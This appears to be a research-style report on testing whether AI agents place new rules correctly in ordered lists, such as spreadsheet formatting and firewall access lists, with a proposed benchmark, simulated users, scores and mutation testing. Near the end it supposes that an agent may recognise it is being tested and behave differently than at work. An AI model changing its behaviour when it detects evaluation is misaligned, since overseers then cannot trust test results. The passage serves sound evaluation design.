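Excel's conditional formatting changes how a cell looks according to its value. If two rules set the same property, such as the fill colour, the rule higher in the list takes precedence. If they set different properties, such as fill colour and bold text, both apply. A "Stop If True" option prevents lower rules from applying. Suppose one rule colours orders of at least 1,000 yellow, and a user asks for orders of at least 5,000 to be green. The green rule has no effect unless it is above the yellow one.

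Excel's menus put a new conditional formatting rule at the top of the list. An agent that writes the file with a program sets the rule's priority number itself and may put the rule last, so the same request can produce different formatting. Comparing cell values wouldn't reveal the error, because formatting doesn't change them. The agent should also compare which formats apply to each cell, especially if staff use the colours to decide which orders to check or pay.

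### Recalculating a copy

An error in one formula can spread to every cell that depends on it. Suppose another cell gives free delivery if the price after discount is at least 5,500, and otherwise charges 80. With a 5% discount, an order of 6,000 costs 5,700 and delivery is free. With a 10% discount, it costs 5,400, so the delivery charge applies and the customer pays 5,480. The correction meant to save the customer 300 saves only 220. The user may never have considered how the two thresholds interact.

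To find such effects, an agent can edit formulas in five steps:

1. It extracts the branches of the formula in order, including the default.
2. It works out which branches overlap, which ones can never apply, and where the new branch could go.
3. It generates test values on both sides of every threshold and combines them with the other conditions, such as returning or new customer.
4. It makes two copies of the workbook, edits one, recalculates both and compares every cell.
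5. It lists all the cells that changed, starting with the ones that the user didn't ask to change.

For the discount formula, the third step can cover every numerical case without a solver. The tests only compare the order value with fixed thresholds, so their results don't change between neighbouring thresholds. Eight checks are enough, using values of 999.99, 1,000, 4,999.99 and 5,000 for both kinds of customer. They also show whether someone wrote ">" instead of ">=". The agent should also try blank cells and text. Excel treats text as greater than any number in a comparison, so an order of 600 entered as text gets the 10% discount.

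Recalculating the real workbook shows only what the edit changes today. If the sheet contains no orders of 5,000 or more, correcting the original formula changes none of the current results, but it will change the result when such an order arrives. The agent therefore needs both the test values and the real data.

The agent should recalculate an unedited copy as well as the edited one, because some cells change on their own, such as those that use today's date or a random number. If it compared the edited copy with old saved values, it would mistake these changes for effects of the edit. The agent must also make sure the recalculation happens. Some programs that write spreadsheet files store a new formula without calculating it, so an agent that reads the file back can get old results or empty cells.

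Comparing every cell is safer than following visible references, because some functions build references from text, and those are easy to miss. The comparison can also reveal exceptions that the edit overwrote. Suppose the discount formula fills a column of 500 rows, except that somebody typed 12% in row 212 for a customer with a special contract. An agent that copies the new formula down the column overwrites the 12%, and the customer's price changes even though the formula and its branch order are correct.

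A list of changed cells can be long, because one discount may affect a row total, a monthly total, a tax figure and a chart. The agent can group the cells by formula and show the largest change in each group. For the discount edit, the user might see that 14 orders get a bigger discount, that three of them lose free delivery, and how much the month's revenue falls.

### Error rates of people and agents

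Raymond Panko, who reviewed spreadsheet research in the 1990s and 2000s, reported that people typically made errors in a few percent of the formula cells they wrote, and that audits found errors in most of the working spreadsheets they covered. If each formula has a 2% chance of being wrong, a sheet with 100 independent formulas has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. Panko's rates cover errors of every kind, so they don't show how often people put branches in the wrong order.

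*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) evaluated more than 18 agents on financial tasks such as building models and analysing scenarios, which are much larger than editing a single formula. Even the strongest agents fell short of basic professional standards, and performance dropped sharply once a task needed more than a few chained calculations. This is a reason to check dependent cells by recalculating them instead of relying on the agent's account of what will change. The result is weaker evidence about small edits, because an agent that changes one discount doesn't have to build the rest of the chain.

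*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tests agents on business workflows, including commercial products such as Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel. It also reports that agents fall well short of what real workflows require, although they had done well on earlier benchmarks. Both sets of results are from mid-2026, so newer agents may do better.

Neither benchmark was designed to test branch order. An agent could lose points for many other reasons, such as a wrong total or a badly laid out sheet, so its overall score doesn't show whether it places branches correctly. Yen and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks concentrated on answering questions and editing single formulas, which is closer to the discount example. But a task with one expected answer can't show whether an agent would notice that a returning customer's order of 6,000 has two possible discounts.

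## Testing whether an agent handles priority correctly

Nobody appears to have published a benchmark of edits to ordered rule lists. The closest work is the small evaluation of Clarify by Mondal and colleagues. Larger benchmarks test how well language models configure networks, but each task has a single correct outcome, so an agent that guessed the user's priorities correctly would score as well as one that asked.

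### What network benchmarks measure

The most useful template for a new test is Cornetto, a benchmark from *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 231 problems is a network with planted faults. The LLM receives the network's layout, its configuration files and a list of requirements that the network violates, such as "router A can reach prefix p". It must find the faulty routers, explain the faults and write a repair.

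The layouts come from real networks with 20 to 754 nodes. The researchers generated the configurations because companies keep theirs private. A network has about 16,100 lines of configuration on average, and most faults affect fewer than 1% of them. The researchers wrote 27 types of fault and combined them into 50 sets of two to eight, so that every feasible pair of types occurs together at least once. They added 27 sets with a single type each, then applied all 77 sets to a small, a medium and a large network.

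Batfish computes how the network behaves before the fault, after the fault and after the repair. Let F be the number of violated requirements that the repair restores, U the number it leaves violated, and R the number of other requirements it breaks. Then

fix score = F ÷ (F + U + R)

regression rate = R ÷ (F + U + R).

If a fault violates 100 requirements and the repair restores 60 but breaks 20 others, the fix score is 50% and the regression rate is 17%. A repair solves the problem only if it restores every violated requirement without breaking any others.

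| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Problems fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 37.2% | 5.4% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.5% | 4.9% | about 3% |
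| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7% | 2.0% | about 1% |

The paper gives the last two success rates as 0.03 and 0.01. These must be fractions (3% and 1%), not percentages, because solving just one of the 231 problems would be a success rate of 0.4%.

Claude 4.5 Opus solved almost as many problems as GPT-5.2 and had a much lower regression rate. But a low regression rate means little without a good fix score, because a model that changes nothing has a rate of zero. All the models did worse on larger networks and often stopped after finding only some of the faults. The strongest models usually did better when given every configuration file than when given only the faulty ones. The models had one attempt at each repair and no tool for checking it. Newer models that can run Batfish themselves would probably solve many more problems.

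Cornetto doesn't test priority, because the intended behaviour is fixed and the model has nobody to ask. Two of its faults do involve order, since each puts a deny-all rule at the top of an access list. But the violated requirements show what to restore, so the model only has to remove that rule. The requirements also cover routers and prefixes, not ports. If an agent put N between rules 2 and 3, "the office can reach the payroll host" would be true before and after the edit, because port 443 was already open. Opening the other ports might not count as a regression.

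Protogeros and colleagues criticise two earlier benchmarks, NetConfEval and NetLLMBench, for relying on indirect measures such as text similarity and ping tests. *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations* (Politis, 2026) gives two sets of commands that switch on the same routing protocol on the same four interfaces but have a text similarity of only 0.55, where 1 means identical. For priority, the more dangerous error is to score two configurations as similar when they behave differently. N as entry 25 and N as entry 35 differ by one digit, but only the first opens the payroll host. A ping test would also miss this difference, because ping doesn't use TCP. Politis compares the resulting routing tables instead, and leaves access lists for future work.

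NetInspector-Bench, from *NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026), comes closer to the subject because it tests whether a model can tell that a request conflicts with an existing policy. Of its 2,224 synthetic samples, 437 violate a security policy. Models missed 35–48% of the violations according to the paper's summary, but 32–58% according to its results table. A random forest, an older machine-learning method, missed only 6% but falsely flagged 16% of the harmless samples. When Zhang and colleagues gave models tools for looking up groups, routes and existing rules, the miss rate fell by more than 30 percentage points. The models in the table are small or old, so the gain from the tools is more informative than the miss rates. The benchmark also stops once the model has reported a conflict, so the model never has to place a rule or ask about it.

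### Generating lists with known overlaps

An ordinary program should generate the rule lists for a test of priority, because it can compute every overlap exactly. *Can AI Outsmart Firewall Errors?*, by Lee and Chen, used language models instead. Each of four models available in June 2025 wrote 50 lists of 100 rules. Every list was supposed to contain two examples each of shadowing, correlation, generalization and redundancy. The researchers made the models number the rules because models often miscount. A brute-force program then found the anomalies in each list. OpenAI's o3 came closest to the specification, while a DeepSeek model often left out correlations. A test that uses conventionally generated lists can still include a similar brute-force checker.

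The generator could work in four steps:

1. It creates an address plan with named groups, such as an office, a quarantined subnet and several server networks.
2. It adds rules until the list has a chosen number of overlaps, conflicts and rules that never apply.
3. It writes a new rule and computes what the list would do with that rule in each position.
4. It applies the test for ambiguous priority and labels the task accordingly.

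Random rules would produce unrealistic lists, so the number of overlaps in each test list should follow counts from real networks. Mondal and colleagues found more than 20 overlaps in 16.3% of the campus access lists whose overlaps went beyond simple subsets. The test needs a larger share of such lists to produce enough ambiguous tasks, but it can report results for lists with few and many overlaps separately.

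### Requests, controls and hidden intentions

Each ambiguous task needs matched controls, which look similar but need no clarification. Without them, an agent could score well by asking for clarification every time.

| Task | What differs | Should the agent ask about priority? | Correct place for the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | "Let the office reach the application servers" | yes, about rules 1 and 3 | depends on the user |
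| Request settles it | adds "but leave the payroll host and quarantined machines as they are" | no | between rules 3 and 6 |
| Comments settle it | comments on rules 1 and 3 say that general permits never override them | no | between rules 3 and 6 |
| Narrower request | asks only for 10.9.1.30 on port 8080 | no | anywhere above rule 6 |
| No conflict | the list lacks rules 1, 3 and 4 | no | anywhere above rule 6 |

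The last control must also omit rule 4, because rule 4 would take effect without rule 3. Two people should read each request independently and discard it if they disagree about whether its wording settles the priority. For example, the phrase "every office machine without exception" may settle it.

The tester then assigns several hidden intentions to each ambiguous request and runs the agent once for each intention, clearing its memory between runs. A hidden intention is a complete decision function g, which assigns an outcome to every possible packet. Mondal and colleagues' function M′ instead maps each input to the rule that should decide it. A test needs only the outcome, so two lists with different rules both count as correct if they produce the same outcomes as g.

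The user may want to protect both the payroll host and the quarantine, only the quarantine, or neither. The test has one run for each intention, but an agent that never asks which is meant sees the same request and the same list in all three. If it makes the same edit each time, it succeeds in at most one run. Varying its edits wouldn't help on average, because each position for N satisfies at most one of the three intentions.

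An agent that asks only about payroll does better, satisfying two of the three intentions. If the user wants the host to stay closed, the agent correctly puts N below rule 3. If the user wants it open, the agent still has to guess about the quarantine, and its guess is right for one of the two remaining intentions.

Some tasks should add the fourth combination, in which quarantined machines may log in to the application servers while the payroll host stays as it is. Achieving this requires exception rules or a reordered list. An agent that never asks can then satisfy at most one of the four combinations. These tasks also show whether an agent asks good questions but then tries to satisfy the answers by choosing a single position for the rule.

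### A simulated user that computes its answers

The simulated user can be a short program. If the agent asks whether 10.1.7.20 should reach 10.9.1.10 on port 8080, the program computes g for that packet and replies "yes" or "no". The same function grades the final list, so the answers are always consistent with the grading. The simulated user in HiL-Bench, by Trinh and colleagues, is instead a language model, which can misread a question.

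The program has to extract a packet from the agent's question. A tool with fields for sender, receiver and port would make this easy, but it would also show the agent what kind of question to ask. A more realistic version accepts ordinary messages and looks for addresses, ports and the names of groups. If it finds no concrete case, it replies, "Can you give me an example?" That is also a fair reply to "Should this rule go above rule 3?", which many real users couldn't answer. The program will fail to interpret some messages, and the tester should read those by hand instead of counting them as needless questions.

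The program can also compute whether a question about a packet is useful, which it is if at least two intentions that fit the earlier answers give different outcomes for that packet. For example, asking whether the office should reach the payroll host on port 443 is not useful, because all the intentions permit it.

In some runs, the simulated user should reply "I don't know" to test whether the agent leaves the handling of the affected traffic unchanged and reports the question as unresolved.

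### Scores

Five scores cover what the agent did, with f_old(x) and f_new(x) again the outcomes of case x before and after the edit:

- **Behavioural match:** the share of tasks in which f_new(x) = g(x) for every x.
- **Unrequested changes:** the cases in which f_new(x) differs from both f_old(x) and g(x).
- **Ambiguity detected:** the share of ambiguous tasks in which the agent asks a useful question before it changes the list.
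- **Needless questions:** the share of controls in which it asks about priority, and the number of questions in any task whose answers could not affect the edit.
- **Questions per task:** the average number, with ambiguous tasks and controls reported separately.

A solver can compute the first two without sampling packets. Counting packets would hide serious errors. For example, if the user wants the payroll host to stay closed and the agent puts N between rules 2 and 3, the new list is still correct for 99.6% of the packets that N matches. Counting the seven blocks into which the existing rules divide those packets is better, because it shows that the edit is wrong for two of the seven.

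Suppose a test has 100 ambiguous tasks and 100 controls, and an agent asks about priority in 70 of the ambiguous tasks and 15 of the controls. Its precision is 70/85 and its recall is 70/100. Precision, recall and F1 are defined as in HiL-Bench's Ask-F1, except that they count tasks instead of questions.

| Agent | Asks in ambiguous tasks | Asks in controls | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
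| Selective | 70 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 82% | 70% | 76% |
| Always asks | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Tosses a coin | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The agent that always asks has an F1 only nine points below the selective agent's, although it cannot tell an ambiguous request from a clear one. With 25 controls instead of 100, its F1 would rise to 89%, while the selective agent, asking in about four of the controls, would get 80%. The tester should therefore publish the rates of asking for ambiguous requests and for controls separately. The selective agent asks 55 percentage points more often when the request is ambiguous, and for the agent that always asks the difference is zero.

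Behavioural match can also make an agent look better than it is. If the selective agent makes the right edit whenever it asks, and guesses correctly in a third of the other ambiguous tasks, it matches the hidden intention in 80 of 100 tasks but makes wrong edits in the other 20 without asking.

Some wrong edits also do more harm than others. An agent that always puts N directly above rule 6 and one that always puts it at the top each satisfy one of the three intentions. Using the earlier illustrative figures of 10 minutes lost to a blocked connection and 200 to an exposed host, the first agent's errors lose about 7 minutes on average across the three intentions, and the second agent's about 133. Asking both questions together would take 4 minutes. Giving the three intentions equal weight is artificial, because few users want to open a quarantine by accident. A score based on time lost, with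 more realistic weights, would give a cautious agent more credit for a sensible default.

With 100 tasks, a measured rate of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The margin is wider if many tasks come from the same template or share a request, since an agent that misreads one will probably misread the others. Evaluators should run each task several times and report the share of tasks where every attempt succeeded.

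### Consistency tests

If a tester reorders a list without changing its behaviour, the agent's decision should stay the same. For example, rules 1 and 2 do not overlap, so the tester can swap them and repeat the request for N. The agent should still ask about payroll and the quarantine, and the same answers should lead to a list that behaves the same way.

The tester has to compare behaviour, because the right position for N can change. Suppose a list has two neighbouring denials that protect different servers, and a new permit conflicts with both. Placed between the denials, the permit overrides the lower one and leaves the upper one in force, but no single position does the reverse. If the tester swaps the denials, an agent may therefore need an exception rule where a position was enough before, and adding one is correct.

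If swapping two conflicting rules changes what happens to the requested traffic, the agent's decision should change too. For example, suppose the request is "let the office reach the payroll host on port 443". In the original list, rule 2 already permits this, so the agent should report that no change is necessary. With rule 3 above rule 2, the host is closed, and the agent has to put a permit above a security denial, with whatever approval the company requires. An agent that responds identically to both lists has ignored their order. A swap may have no effect if an earlier rule already decides the packets that both rules match, so a solver should label each swap by whether it changes the outcome before the test.

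Some inconsistency is random variation. An agent that asks about priority in 70% of runs, whatever the order, will make the same choice in two runs only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The tester should also run the unchanged list twice and compare how often those two runs agree with how often runs of the original and reordered lists agree. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), a study of safety tests for agents that use tools, repeats each evaluation with its rules in five random orders and reports the spread of the results as well as the average.

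### Varying the conditions

An agent that handles six rules may fail with 2,000, so the tester should vary the list's length. The tester should also vary the syntax by writing the same decision function for a Cisco router, pf and nftables, and could use lists with no comments, accurate comments and misleading comments. Four lengths, three syntaxes and three comment conditions make 36 combinations, but 12 are enough to include every pair of conditions, using the same method that Protogeros and colleagues used for faults.

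Switching from first-match to last-match evaluation tests whether an agent carries over habits from other products. Reversing the six rules gives a last-match list with the same behaviour, with "deny everything" first and rule 1 last. The most cautious working position for N is now the second line. An agent that adds N at the end opens both the payroll host and the quarantined logins.

Any misleading comments in the test rules should be about facts the agent can check. A comment might say that rule 4 is the only protection for the payroll host, when that rule never decides a packet. Another might wrongly say that lower rules take precedence on a first-match device. It would be unfair to penalize the agent for believing a false comment about what the user wants, unless the task includes a clue that the comment is false, such as a ticket that has expired or names a different server.

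A harder version of the test could spread the rules over several routers. Ding and colleagues explain that a denial works if it is on at least one interface of every path the traffic can take, while a permit has to be on every interface of every path. An agent could then place N correctly in one list and still fail because it overlooked another.

### Planted faults

The tester also has to check that the grading program catches wrong edits. Mutation testing, a method from software engineering, does this by planting small faults to create "mutants" of the original. A test "kills" a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original. *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (Martin and Xie, 2007) adapts the method to XACML with 11 kinds of fault, such as inverting a rule's effect or changing the combining algorithm. In one of its examples, the last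 rule of a first-applicable policy permits everything, so changing the algorithm to permit-overrides makes the policy permit every request.

The tester can start from a correct edit with N directly below rule 3 and move N to each of the six other positions. Two of these moves change no packet's outcome, so they are equivalent mutants and the grading program should accept them. The other four are faults, and the program should reject them. The mutation score is the fraction of non-equivalent mutants that the program catches, so here it should be four out of four.

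Hand-picked or random packets may not show whether an agent handled priority correctly. On a conference-management policy, Martin and Xie found that 50 random requests detected none of 82 deliberately faulty versions of the policy, while 15 requests generated by comparing versions of the policy detected 79. On a simpler policy, random requests detected slightly more of the faulty versions than the generated requests did (50% versus 45%).

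*Towards a Theory on Testing XACML Policies* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) explains why tests miss faults. Its 14 kinds of fault include two for incorrect rule order. To reveal a fault, a request must reach the faulty part of the policy, produce a different result there, and change the final decision. If someone swaps rules 2 and 3, only packets from the office to the payroll host on port 443 meet these conditions. A tester could check rule 2 with a packet to another application server and rule 3 with a packet to the payroll host on port 8080, which would use both rules without revealing the swap. Xu and colleagues report that tests designed to cover every rule caught 50–64% of planted faults in one set of experiments, and as few as 26% for some policies in later work. For firewall lists, the grading program should therefore use a solver to compare f_new with g.

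Even a formal checker can contain mistakes. *Text2NGAC* (2026), which uses language models to extract access policies from text, tested its own verifier by planting eight kinds of fault. The test exposed a gap that had shipped unnoticed and was then repaired.

Planted faults can also become tasks for the agent. The tester might give it a list with N as entry 25 and ask it to review yesterday's change. The tester could also turn a permission into a prohibition, or add a rule that exposes how the system's default works, as *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) proposes. The agent should find the real faults and leave the equivalent mutants alone.

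### What could distort the results

Synthetic lists lack the history of real ones. In a company's firewall, an odd rule may have an old ticket, a former owner or a matching rule on another device, but a test on synthetic lists gives little credit to an agent that investigates such clues. Companies could run the same test privately on copies of their own lists, with the people responsible for the rules writing down their intentions and hiding them from the agent. If the results on real and synthetic lists agreed, that would be good evidence that the synthetic results apply to real lists.

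The simulated user is also more reliable than a person. It answers at once, however many questions the agent asks, and always has a definite goal. In Zhou's planning study, people were far more likely than a simulated user to leave out the fact that an agent needed. A smaller trial with real administrators should check whether they understand the questions and answer them correctly.

An agent may recognise that it is being tested and ask more often than it would at work, because a tidy list, a short request and a tool for contacting the user all suggest that asking is the right response. The tester can hide the ambiguous edits among routine jobs, such as renaming rules or reading logs, and see whether the agent asks about them less often. If a product records its agents' questions, the tester can also compare the test with ordinary use. Agents may ask less in ordinary use because fewer requests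 are ambiguous, so this comparison needs edits whose conflicts someone has computed.

Finally, later models may train on published tasks. Trinh and colleagues keep 100 of HiL-Bench's 300 tasks private for this reason. A generator can produce new lists for every evaluation, but a model could still learn that the generator's ambiguous tasks always involve a payroll host or a quarantine. The tester should keep some types of conflict out of the public version and check whether the agent handles them as well as the public ones.
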